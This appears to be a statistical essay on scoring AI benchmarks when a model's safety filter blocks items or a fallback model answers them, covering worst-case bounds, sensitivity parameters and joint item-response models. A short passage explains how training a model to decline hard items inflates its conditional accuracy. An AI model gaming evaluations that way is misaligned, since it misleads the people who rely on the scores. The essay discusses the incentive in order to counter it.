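Comparing all three models on the untouched tasks is fair in one respect, because they face the same items. The tasks that triggered the fallback were probably no harder for GPT-5.5, since it did about as well on the composite as on the untouched tasks. Fable 5's lower result on those tasks is then more likely to come from the weaker model taking over than from harder work. However, the percentages are not quite consistent. If 35% of the tasks had used the fallback, the composite would be 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that about 15% did, so it must rest on a different mix of tasks.

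The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, initially produced no verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize requires providers to retain nothing from the semi-private tasks it uses for verified scores, because a leaked task no longer tests whether a model can handle something new, so it declined to run the test. The reason was unrelated to how the model would have answered, but without any results there was no score to correct. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no entry for ARC-AGI-3.

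*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, and that testing the model without them would not settle the question. Its reasons are that the public can't use the version without the classifiers, and that the version with them keeps changing. The first reason applies only when the score is meant to describe the product, because a safety team wants to know what the model can do without the classifiers.

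Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and then re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which also flagged harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, which tests software engineering, the score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in debugging from system logs and similar data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. If the classifier explains the drop, the product became less successful at software engineering even though the underlying model's ability did not change. Reports of a product score should therefore give the model name, the date and a description of the safeguards.

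### Why a fallback answer does not fill the gap

For items Fable 5 refused, the third target requires Fable 5's own mark, Y, but the fallback supplies Z. The data then look complete because every item has a mark. Using Z in place of Y assumes that both models would get the same share of the refused items right, which is an odd assumption in a test of whether the new model is better.

ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, is the extreme case, with a fallback rate of 100% according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A blended score for Fable 5 on it would therefore be a score for Opus 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports ProgramBench scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that using Opus 4.8's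 score would understate the underlying model's performance by about five points. Mythos 5 is a much better stand-in for the missing answers, but outside evaluators had no access to it.

When the fallback answers only some of the items, it narrows the gap between the two models' scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with the fallback answering 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 produced both sets of answers to those questions, so apart from random variation, the whole lead comes from the other 91%. A 7-point lead overall therefore means a lead of about 7.7 points on the questions Fable 5 answered. The blended score would accurately reflect Fable 5's ability only if Fable 5 had no advantage over Opus 4.8 on the remaining 9%.

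When a second model takes over a long task after a refusal, the score may not measure either model alone. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that on several of them most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had begun the analysis. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends falling back to another model so that this work is not lost, which is sensible for a user. For an evaluator, however, the second model's success or failure then depends partly on the first model's unfinished analysis. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so an evaluator who saved only the answers could not tell which tasks were affected.

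A fallback answer, like any other model's result, is still useful evidence of how hard the refused item is. The analyst should enter it in a separate row as Opus 4.8's result.

### The case for counting gaps as wrong

Many benchmarks count every missing answer as wrong, whatever its cause. The main argument for this is that scoring a model only on the items it answers gives it an incentive to decline hard ones. Suppose a model answers n items and gets c right. If it had declined one of those items, on which its chance of success was p, its expected accuracy on the rest would be (c − p)/(n − 1) instead of c/n. This is higher whenever p is less than c/n, so declining an item raises the expected score if the model's chance on that item is below its average.

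Declining hard items can greatly raise a model's conditional accuracy, which is its accuracy on the items it answers. For example, a model might get 90% of 50 easy items right and half of 50 hard ones. If it answers all 100, it scores 70%. If it declines the hard items, its conditional accuracy rises to 90%, although it gets only 45 items right instead of 70. Its raw accuracy, which counts declined items as wrong, would fall to 45%, so a developer would gain nothing on that measure by training the model to decline.

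Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow this reasoning in *JMed48k*. They tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams in 11 health professions and divided each model's correct answers by the full number of questions, so refusals, unreadable answers, API errors and timeouts count as wrong. They argue that a fixed denominator stops a system from raising its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult questions, and that a licensing exam measures correct answers, not selective abstention. This is a good argument for counting refusals as wrong, because developers can influence them through training, but it gives little reason to do the same for server errors, which no developer would gain by causing.

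Their own data also show what this rule does to an estimate. Xun and colleagues gave models the 2,579 questions that come with images, first with the images and then without them. The drop in accuracy measures how much a model relies on the images. Without the images, GPT-5 refused 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, typically explaining that the figure was missing. The estimated drop, in percentage points, depends heavily on how those refusals count:

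| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Refused questions dropped | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Filled in from forced guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |

The first treatment, counting gaps as wrong, produces the largest effect of the three, although Xun and colleagues call it the most conservative. It is cautious for a single accuracy score, but it exaggerates the difference between two conditions when all the gaps are in one of them. It also makes GPT-5 mini look slightly more dependent on images than GPT-5, while the other two treatments make GPT-5 look more dependent.

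Xun and colleagues sent the refused questions again and told the models to choose an answer even if they could not see the figure. About 25% of these forced answers were right, compared with about 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 mini got about 62% right on the questions it had answered without images. Dropping its refusals therefore amounts to scoring it at 62% on questions where it could manage about 25%. Counting them as wrong scores it at 0% on those questions, which is closer to 25%.

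On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 85% of the questions that Fable 5 refused, so Fable 5 would almost certainly have got some of them right. GPT-5 mini declined because it could not see what it needed, while Anthropic's classifiers blocked questions because of their subject. Asking again works only for refusals like GPT-5 mini's, because a filter that blocked a question once will probably block it again.

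Counting gaps as wrong has a drawback even as an incentive, because it rewards guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four widely used benchmarks and finds that none gives any credit for declining. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who select or train models on such scores favour models that answer when they should not. A traditional remedy in human exams is to deduct a third of a point for each wrong answer to a four-option question, which brings the expected gain from blind guessing to zero. Declining then scores the same on average as a blind guess, but still scores less than answering when the model has a better than random chance of being right.

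### The case for reporting a profile

Psychometricians have proposed a different solution, which is to stop combining ability and nonresponse into one number. Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier argued for this in *Reframing country rankings in educational assessments* (*Science*, 2021), using data from the PISA school tests. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), they used computer logs of the time students spent on each question to separate accuracy, speed and response propensity, which here means how many questions a student answers in the time available. Students in some countries worked carefully and left more questions unanswered, while students in others finished quickly and made more mistakes. The ranking of countries changed with the weight given to each component.

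In The Educator's *Why we shouldn't write off PISA*, the three researchers give a practical reason for the separation. A student may score low through lack of knowledge, lack of effort or poor time management, and each calls for a different response from the school. Similarly, an AI user needs a better model if the current one fails at a task, but a fallback or a different provider may be enough if a filter blocks the task.

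A simple profile, with the share of items answered and the accuracy on those items, is enough to support several decisions. Suppose model A answers all of 100 items and gets 70 right, while model B answers 80 and gets 64 right. A has higher raw accuracy (70% to 64%), but B has higher conditional accuracy (80% to 70%). A user who can send B's 20 refused items to a second model should choose B if that model would get more than six of them right, which the user couldn't work out from either accuracy score alone.

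Artificial Analysis (2026) reports something similar for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5, and got 67.2% of all questions right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. But when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 72.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore both knew more and guessed more than Fable 5, but the overall score does not show either change because the two effects cancelled out and left the versions level.

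The incentive argument still applies to a profile. Published rankings usually need a single number, and a developer can still raise the accuracy component by making the model decline hard items. Readers could see from the share answered that items are missing, but not how much their absence raised the accuracy. In the earlier example, the model that declined the hard half would have a profile of 50% answered and 90% accurate, and so would a model that could answer 90% of all items correctly but whose filter blocked a random half of them.

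Counting gaps as wrong is therefore the better rule for a leaderboard that developers compete on, provided that the leaderboard measures the product and the evaluator says so. A profile is better for describing a model, because readers can apply the target they need. But to serve the third target, the profile's accuracy component must estimate ability in a way that accounts for which items the model left unanswered and why. A model's profile can also become outdated sooner than a student's, because much of Fable 5's tendency to refuse comes from a filter that Anthropic can change without touching the model, whereas a student's tendency to skip questions is a trait of the student.

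## Calculating how far the missing answers could move the score

The accuracy a model would have had if it had answered every item depends partly on answers that nobody saw. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, study this quantity for models that sort inputs into categories and may decline some of them. They show that it can't be estimated if the model always declines certain inputs, because the model could do arbitrarily badly on those without changing the observed data. A safety filter that blocks the same items on every run causes the same problem. The evaluator can still calculate how far the blocked items could move the score, using only arithmetic.

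### Worst-case bounds

Let m be the share of items with no answer, c the conditional accuracy, and q the accuracy the model would have had on the missing items. Then

accuracy on all items = (1 − m)c + mq

The evaluator knows m and c, and q must lie between 0 and 1. Setting q = 0 gives the lower bound, (1 − m)c, which is raw accuracy. Setting q = 1 gives the upper bound, (1 − m)c + m. The bounds differ by m, the share of answers missing.

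These are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who began the formal study of them in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had suggested a similar calculation for surveys in 1954. Cochran later played it down because the possible errors were too large to be useful.

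For example, Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on 1,273 MedQA questions. It missed 258, including 222 refusals, so it answered 1,015 correctly and 36 incorrectly.

- If it would have got every refused question wrong, its accuracy is 1,015/1,273, or 79.7%.
- If it would have got every one right, its accuracy is 1,237/1,273, or 97.2%.
- Its conditional accuracy is 1,015/1,051, or 96.6%.

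The first and third figures match those in the paper. Conditional accuracy, 96.6%, is almost at the top of the range because nearly all of Fable 5's answers were correct. The true figure could therefore be at most 0.6 points higher, but up to 16.8 points lower.

Only an outside assumption about the refused questions can narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that worst-case bounds carry no risk of a wrong model, because they rest on the evidence alone. Any narrower range carries some risk, and the conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions get stronger, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

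However, some assumptions reduce credibility very little. Each MedQA question has four answer options, so a model guessing at random would get about a quarter of the refused questions right. If we assume Fable 5 would have done at least that well, the lower bound rises from 79.7% to 84.1%.

The bounds so far apply only to these 1,273 questions. If the evaluator treats them as a sample from a larger pool, there is sampling error too. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), which had to estimate scores for pairings of papers and reviewers that never took place, accounts for this by extending the range at both ends, using a method by Imbens and Manski. With a range this wide, the method adds about 1.64 standard errors at each end instead of the usual 1.96, because the true value can't be near both ends at once. For MedQA this gives 77.9% to 97.9%. A larger exam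 with the same refusal rate would reduce the 2.6 points of that range that come from sampling error, but not the 17.4 points that come from missing answers.

### When the bounds settle a ranking

A model certainly outscores a rival on a set of items if its lower bound is above the rival's upper bound. In Okonkwo and colleagues' results, Fable 5 refused at least 8% of items on each of six benchmarks. The last column below gives the share of those refused items that Fable 5 would have had to answer correctly to match the best of the other three models.

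| Benchmark | Refused | Bounds for Fable 5 | Best other model | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, images | 8.0% | 73.8–81.8% | GPT-5, 67.2% | None |
| MedXpertQA Text | 12.4% | 57.7–70.2% | GPT-5, 54.6% | None |
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7–97.2% | GPT-5, 96.0% | 93% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0–85.0% | Opus 4.6, 76.6% | 58% |
| PathVQA | 41.5% | 17.0–58.5% | Opus 4.8, 21.6% | 11% |
| RareBench | 99.4% | 0.4–99.7% | GPT-5, 27.7% | 28% |

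Fable 5 comes first on both versions of MedXpertQA even if all the items it refused are counted as wrong, so this result requires no assumptions about the refusals. The only remaining uncertainty is sampling error. On the text version, its worst-case lead over GPT-5 is 3.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.9 if the two models' results are treated as independent.

Wide bounds can still be useful if other models' scores fall outside them. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue slides, Fable 5's bounds span more than 40 points, but even its lower bound is above the scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which are both below 10%. Only the comparison with Opus 4.8 remains unresolved.

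On RareBench the bounds exclude almost no scores. Okonkwo and colleagues tried a reworded prompt on the refused cases and got 104 more answers, and Fable 5's first-ranked diagnosis was right in 39.4% of them. Assuming the wording does not affect accuracy, adding these 41 right answers to the original four changes the bounds to 4.0% and 94.1%. The 39.4% is above the 28% that Fable 5 would need to match GPT-5, but it comes from the tenth of cases that got past the filter, which may differ from the rest.

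The same model can have narrow bounds on one benchmark and very wide ones on another. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the fallback was involved in 23 of 267 tasks. The score was 85.02% with the fallback and 79.03% with those tasks counted as failures. Counting them all as successes would give 87.6%, so Fable 5.1's own accuracy is between 79.0% and 87.6%. On SRE Bench, where the fallback was involved in 195 of 262 tasks, the bounds are 10.7% and 85.1%.

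Models are much harder to rank when both leave many items unanswered. In a simulation by Choe and colleagues, classifier A answers 55% of inputs and gets 86% of those right, while classifier B answers 62% and gets 81% right. If they had to answer everything, A would score 86% and B 74%. Conditional accuracy puts A ahead by 5 points, less than half its true lead of 12. The worst-case bounds are 47% to 92% for A and 50% to 88% for B, and they overlap too much to show which classifier is more accurate.

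### The tipping point and δ

When a rival's score is inside the bounds, the evaluator can calculate the tipping point, which is the share of missing items the model would have had to get right to change the ranking. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on MedQA, or about 1,209 right answers. Fable 5 got 1,015 right and refused 222 questions, so it passes Opus 4.8 if it would have got more than 194 of the refused questions right, or about 87.5%. To pass GPT-5, it needs more than 207, or about 93%. Opus 4.8 also refused 0.4% of the questions. If it would have got all of those right, Fable 5's tipping point against it rises to about 90%.

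Is 87.5% a lot to ask? It depends on how well the model did elsewhere. For a model that gets 96.6% of answered questions right, 87.5% on the refused ones would be a marked drop, whereas for a model that gets 60% right it would be an implausible improvement. A sensitivity parameter, δ (delta), puts the comparison on a common scale. It is the difference in log-odds between accuracy on the missing items and accuracy on the answered ones:

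δ = ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(c / (1 − c))

Fable 5's odds of being right on an answered question are 1,015 to 36, or 28.2 to 1, and the logarithm of 28.2 is 3.34. At the tipping point against Opus 4.8, its odds on refused questions would be 7 to 1, about a quarter of its odds on answered ones. The logarithm of 7 is 1.95, so the difference in log odds is −1.4.

| δ | Accuracy on refused questions | Accuracy on all questions |
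|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0% | 79.7% |
| −3 | 58% | 89.9% |
| −2 | 79% | 93.6% |
| −1.4 | 87% | 95.0% (level with Opus 4.8) |
| −0.7 | 93% | 96.0% (level with GPT-5) |
| 0 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| +1 | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| +∞ | 100% | 97.2% |

The parameter δ comes from clinical trials. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, call the ratio of the two odds the "informative missingness odds ratio", and δ is its logarithm. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, use the logarithm itself in smoking cessation trials, where researchers commonly count everyone who drops out as a smoker. That convention corresponds to an infinite value of δ, as does raw accuracy on a benchmark, which counts every missing answer as wrong. At δ = 0, people with missing outcomes have the same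 success rate as the others in their group, so the data are missing at random. Jackson and colleagues stress that the data contain no information about δ, so the analyst has to choose a range of values and report the result for each.

The same δ moves a percentage near 50% further than one near 0% or 100%. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, among people who were not smoking at the start, 63% of those whose later status was known were smoking at the end. With δ = 1, the figure for those whose later status was unknown is 82%. Among people who were smoking at the start, the same δ raises 80% to 92%. Jackson and colleagues let δ differ between such subgroups, and a benchmark evaluator can do the same, for instance by using one value for basic-science questions and another for clinical ones.

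When two models both refuse items, each needs its own value of δ, and the comparison is most sensitive to the difference between those values. Jackson and colleagues reanalysed a smoking trial in which an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment. The ratio stayed between 0.62 and 0.72 when they made the same assumption about dropouts in both groups, but ranged from 0.40 to 1.05 when the assumptions differed.

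The tipping point also doesn't account for sampling error, which can make a lead doubtful much sooner. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, on missing patient questionnaires, gives a simulated example. The estimated benefit of a treatment vanishes if non-responders in the treatment group were 7.2 points worse than predicted, but the 95% interval already includes zero at 4.7 points. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is less secure than that. At δ = 0 it is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 3.2 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Any negative δ therefore puts zero inside the interval, well before the estimate reverses at δ = −1.4. Comparing the models question by question would probably give a narrower interval, since both were given the same questions.

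### Narrowing the range with reasons

The logs are the first place to look for plausible values of δ. Higgins and colleagues propose choosing an assumption for each recorded reason for missing data. In trials of a schizophrenia drug, they counted patients as failures if they left because the treatment was not working, and assumed that patients lost for administrative reasons had the same success rate as the others in their group.

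Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 items and gets 800 right. The worst-case bounds are 80%, if all 100 missing answers would have been wrong, and 90%, if all would have been right. The log shows that 30 answers are missing because the model reached its token limit, 20 because of server errors and 50 because a filter blocked them. If the evaluator counts the first 30 as failures and assumes the 20 lost to server errors would have matched the model's 88.9% accuracy on answered items, only the 50 blocked items remain unresolved, and the bounds narrow to 81.8% and 86.8%.

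Sometimes the evaluator suspects that only some of the missing answers are informative but can't tell which. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for this case from an assumed share of informative gaps. If half of Fable 5's MedQA refusals were informative and it would have got 96.6% of the other half right, its accuracy would be between 88.2% and 96.9%. The same calculation gives the largest informative share at which Fable 5 is sure to stay ahead of Opus 4.8, which is about 9% of the refusals.

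They also consider assumptions about whether Fable 5 would have done better or worse on refused questions than on answered ones. If it would have done no better, the upper bound falls only from 97.2% to 96.6%. If it would have done no worse, the lower bound rises to 96.6% and Fable 5 beats all three rivals. Because the second assumption settles the comparison, it needs much better support than the first.

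Manski also describes a method that combines several ranges for the same quantity. If three groups of patients have survival rates between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%, and the true rate is the same in all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. An evaluator could do this with one AI model that two companies serve behind different filters. But this assumes the model is equally accurate in both places, which can easily be false. Ozelim and Zenil's two copies of gpt-oss-20b had very different accuracy despite having identical weights.

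### Using other models' answers

Other models' results on the refused items are often the best evidence about q. On MedQA, all three comparison models were right on 215 of the questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 got only 36 wrong, so at least 179 of those 215 were among the 222 it refused.

If Fable 5 would have answered those 179 items correctly, its accuracy is at least 1,194/1,273, or 93.8%. The range shrinks from 17.4 points to 3.4 but still contains the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. So the published overlap makes a large fall in Fable 5's ability implausible, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5 is the best of the four.

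The figure of 179 is a worst case, correct only if all 36 of Fable 5's wrong answers were on questions that the other three got right. If 20 or fewer of the wrong answers were on such questions, the other three got at least 195 of the refused questions right, which is enough to pass Opus 4.8. Passing GPT-5 in the same way requires seven or fewer such wrong answers. Anyone with the question-by-question results could count the refused questions that the other three got right.

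Using the other models' success to estimate Fable 5's assumes that, among questions all three got right, Fable 5 would have done as well on those it refused as on those it answered. All three comparison models were right on at least 85% of the exam, or about 1,085 questions. Fable 5 missed 215 of these, counting refusals, so it got at least 870 right. At most 36 of the 215 were wrong answers, so it was right on at least 96% of the ones it answered.

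The assumption would fail if Fable 5 were especially weak in the subjects that its filter blocks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) provides some evidence against this, because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5 scored 62.7 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, while Opus 4.8 scored 59.3. On the professional version, their scores were 66.0 and 56.9. Mythos 5 also led on both parts of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark. These tests differ from MedQA's basic-science questions, but a model with a serious gap in biology would be unlikely to do so well on them.

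The subtraction that gives 179 on MedQA does not give a positive number on PubMedQA. All three other models were right on 121 (34.6%) of Fable 5's 350 misses there, but all 121 could be among the 150 items that Fable 5 answered incorrectly, rather than the items it refused. Evaluators should therefore report other models' results on the refused items separately from their results on the items the tested model answered incorrectly.

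With separate results, an evaluator can estimate q without assuming that the models are equally good. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customer ratings that are missing because of what the rating would have been. A language model reads each conversation and measures the customer's satisfaction. The measurement can be inaccurate, but among customers with the same true rating and other recorded facts, it must be unrelated to whether they left a rating. In semi-synthetic tests on real customer-service conversations, adding the measurement made the bounds about 89% narrower.

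On a benchmark, a second model's mark can play the part of the measurement. Suppose the second model is right on 90% of the answered items that the tested model got right and on 40% of those it got wrong. On the refused items, the second model is right 70% of the time. If the first two rates also hold among refused items, then

0.7 = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.6. The tested model would have got 60% of the refused items right, even though the second model got 70%.

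The estimate of q will be too low if the filter tends to block hard items, because the second model will then do worse on refused items than on answered ones, even among items the tested model would get right. Doing the calculation separately for items of similar difficulty reduces this error.

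## Building a joint model of answers and missingness

Bounds and tipping points leave the evaluator to judge how well an AI model would have done on the items it did not answer. A joint model estimates this from the data, but requires stronger assumptions. It describes scores and missing answers together, so the pattern of items an AI model leaves unanswered can change the estimate of its ability. Economists and medical statisticians developed the idea, and psychometricians later adapted it to tests.

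### From wages to lung function

The economist James Heckman published the best-known early version in 1979. The standard example is wages, which a survey can record only for people who have a job. One equation describes the wage each person could earn, and another describes an unobserved inclination to work:

wage = βx + u

inclination = γw + v

The survey records a wage only if the inclination is above zero. x and w are recorded facts, such as education and number of children, and β and γ are their effects. The remainders, u and v, follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ (rho).

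If ρ is positive, people who work for reasons the survey did not record also tend to earn more for unrecorded reasons, so the recorded wages are too high on average. Suppose half the people with a given education and family have jobs. With ρ = 0.5, their average wage is 0.4 standard deviations higher than the group's average would be if everyone worked. Heckman showed how to estimate this excess from the second equation and correct for it.

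The correction depends on an assumption of normality. *Addressing nonresponse for categorical data items using full information maximum likelihood* names bivariate normality as the assumption behind selection models of this type. In their work on missing customer ratings, Chen and colleagues list Heckman's model among methods with "strong parametric structural assumptions".

Wu and Carroll (1988) had repeated measurements instead of one wage per person. In their lung-function example, each patient has a starting level and a rate of decline, and patients whose lungs are failing may stop attending. Wu and Carroll treated the level and the rate as random effects, b₁ and b₂. In the notation of *Shared Parameter Models*, a patient's measurements follow a line with that level and slope, and the chance of dropping out at each visit, π, depends on the same two values:

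g(π) = ψ₀ + ψ₁b₁ + ψ₂b₂

The function g converts probabilities to an unlimited scale, such as log-odds. Under this model, an early departure can itself be evidence of a steep decline.

Ibrahim and Molenberghs describe two successors to Wu and Carroll's model. Wu and Bailey (1989) proved that, under that model, a patient's expected slope steadily rises or falls with the time of dropout. They therefore left out the dropout equation and made the slope depend directly on that time. Follmann and Wu (1995), in *An Approximate Generalized Linear Model with Random Effects for Informative Missing Data*, extended this approach to a wider family of models, including models for yes-or-no outcomes such as the marks on a benchmark.

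### Three ways to write the joint distribution

Statisticians write the joint distribution of Y and R in three ways, where u stands for one or more random effects:

| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection model | f(Y, R) = f(Y) × f(R given Y) |
| Pattern-mixture model | f(Y, R) = f(R) × f(Y given R) |
| Shared-parameter model | f(Y, R) = ∫ f(Y given u) × f(R given u) × f(u) du |

The same set of results can fit all three. Take an invented leaderboard of many AI models, and suppose that we somehow knew the missing marks:

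| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 54% | 24% |
| Missing | 6% | 16% |

A selection model first specifies the share of items the AI models would get right if they answered every item, then how often they answer the items they would get right and the ones they would get wrong. For example, they might get 60% of all items right, but answer only 90% of those items and 60% of the rest.

A pattern-mixture model first describes which items are missing, then models accuracy separately for answered and missing items. The AI models answer 78% of items, with 69% accuracy on those and 27% on the rest. The sensitivity parameter δ from the previous section is a parameter of this type of model. Here it is −1.8, the log-odds of a correct answer on missing items minus the log-odds on answered items.

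A shared-parameter model assumes that an unobserved trait affects both whether an AI model answers an item and whether its answer would be right. Suppose 60% of the AI models are strong and would get 84% of all items right, but answer only 98% of them. The other 40% are weak and would get 24% right, but answer only 48%. Within each group, whether an answer is missing is independent of whether it would be right. The share of items both answered and right is still 0.6 × 0.84 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.24 × 0.48, or 54%, and the other three cells also match.

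The first two formulas hold for any data because they follow from the rules of probability. The third also assumes that Y and R are independent given u, which is called latent ignorability. Averaging over u makes Y and R dependent again, so the answers are missing not at random.

Ibrahim and Molenberghs compare the practical merits of the first two forms. A selection model directly describes the full set of outcomes, which is usually what the analyst wants. However, it is unclear what the constraints needed to fit it imply about the unobserved outcomes. A pattern-mixture model makes explicit which quantities the data cannot supply, such as the 27% above, but the analyst has to average over the patterns of missing items to get an overall result. That soon becomes impractical on a benchmark, since even ten items have 1,024 possible patterns.

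According to *Shared Parameter Models*, the main advantage of a shared-parameter model is that it needs only a few random effects, however many items there are, and the main drawback is that the resulting missingness mechanism is often hard to understand.

Hedeker, in *Modeling Effectiveness Trial Data with Missing Observations*, fitted two of these forms to one schizophrenia trial. Of 437 patients, 35% of those on placebo and 19% of those on a drug had no measurement at week six. Severity runs from 1 to 7, and his estimates imply the following advantages for the drug at week six:

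| Analysis | Advantage of the drug, in points |
|---|---|
| Only patients measured at week six | 1.12 |
| All patients, assuming missing at random | 1.52 |
| Pattern-mixture model | 1.50 |
| Shared-parameter model | 1.72 |

All four analyses favour the drug. The shared-parameter model gives the largest benefit because, in that model, patients on the drug who improved fastest were the most likely to drop out. Its estimate is about 0.2 points larger than the missing-at-random estimate, while the pattern-mixture estimate is almost the same as the missing-at-random one. The two models that allow for informative dropout therefore lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Hedeker advises against relying on a single model of this kind.

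### An item response model for the gaps

On a test, the natural random effect is ability. Bacci and Bartolucci (2015), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, trace the test version to Lord, who suggested in 1983 that responses depend on ability and a second unobserved trait, the respondent's "temperament", or tendency to respond. Holman and Glas developed this into a general procedure in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models* (2005).

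The procedure treats the table of missing answers as a second test of the same respondents, in which any answer counts as a success. The joint model for a benchmark then has three parts.

The first part is the two-parameter model for the marks, as before:

P(Y_ij = 1 given θ_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

The second part has the same shape but describes whether AI model i answers item j at all:

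P(R_ij = 1 given ξ_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c_j(ξ_i − d_j)))

Here ξ is the response propensity, and d is how hard it is to get an answer to the item, right or wrong. The slope c is how sharply the chance of an answer rises with ξ. With c = 1, an AI model of average propensity (ξ = 0) has a 95% chance of answering an item with d = −3 and a 27% chance of answering one with d = 1. An easy toxicology question could have a low b and a high d, because most AI models could answer it correctly but a filter often blocks the answer.

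The third part connects the first two by drawing each AI model's pair of traits (θ, ξ) from a bivariate normal distribution with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ. AI models that leave more items unanswered tend to be weaker if ρ is positive and stronger if it is negative. A negative ρ could arise when the newest models have the strictest filters.

Putting the parts together gives the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of everything the evaluator observed. For one AI model it is

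L_i = ∬ [product of P(Y_ij given θ) over answered items] × [product of P(R_ij given ξ) over all items] × φ(θ, ξ; ρ) dθ dξ

The first bracket is the probability of the observed marks for an AI model with ability θ. Missing marks drop out because each is either right or wrong, and under latent ignorability those two probabilities add up to 1. The second bracket is the probability of the pattern of missing answers, and it includes every item because the evaluator always knows whether an answer arrived. The last factor, φ, is the bivariate normal density, which describes how common each combination of θ and ξ is. The double integral adds up all combinations, since nobody observes θ or ξ. Multiplying L_i over all AI models gives the likelihood of the whole data set.

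When ρ = 0, φ factors into one part for θ and another for ξ, and so does the integral. The θ part is then the ordinary item response likelihood, so the missing answers are ignorable. They can therefore affect the ability estimate only through ρ.

### Estimating the model

No formula solves the double integral exactly. Quadrature approximates it by a weighted sum over a grid of trait values, and a grid with only four points is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose strong AI models get 80% of items right and weak ones 40%, and that AI models with a high propensity answer 90% of items and those with a low one 60%. The tested model answers seven of ten items and gets five right:

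| Ability | Propensity | Starting weight | Probability of marks | Probability of gaps | Weight after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | 0.35 | 0.0037 | 0.0018 | 28% |
| Weak | High | 0.15 | 0.0037 | 0.0005 | 3% |
| Strong | Low | 0.15 | 0.0131 | 0.0018 | 42% |
| Strong | High | 0.35 | 0.0131 | 0.0005 | 26% |

Multiplying each row's starting weight by its two probabilities and adding the results across the four rows gives the likelihood. Each row's share of that sum is its updated weight. The probability that the AI model is strong is 69%, compared with 78% from the marks alone. The three gaps lower the probability because they suggest a low propensity, which is more common among weak models in this population.

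The starting weights and the item parameters are also unknown, so the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm begins with guesses for them and computes the last column for every AI model. It then re-estimates the parameters as if each AI model were divided among the rows in those proportions, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A realistic grid might have 15 values per trait, giving 225 points for two traits and 3,375 for three. Medical statisticians also use quadrature for larger systems. *Analysis of longitudinal data* uses it to fit three submodels, for the timing of medical visits, their cost and the risk of death, joined through correlated random effects.

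The main alternative is Bayesian sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible values for each unknown in turn. In *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, Guo and Xu (2019) prove that maximum-likelihood estimates of the item parameters approach the true values as the number of examinees grows. Their proof takes the relationship between the two traits as known, so they use 20,000 rounds of sampling to estimate it.

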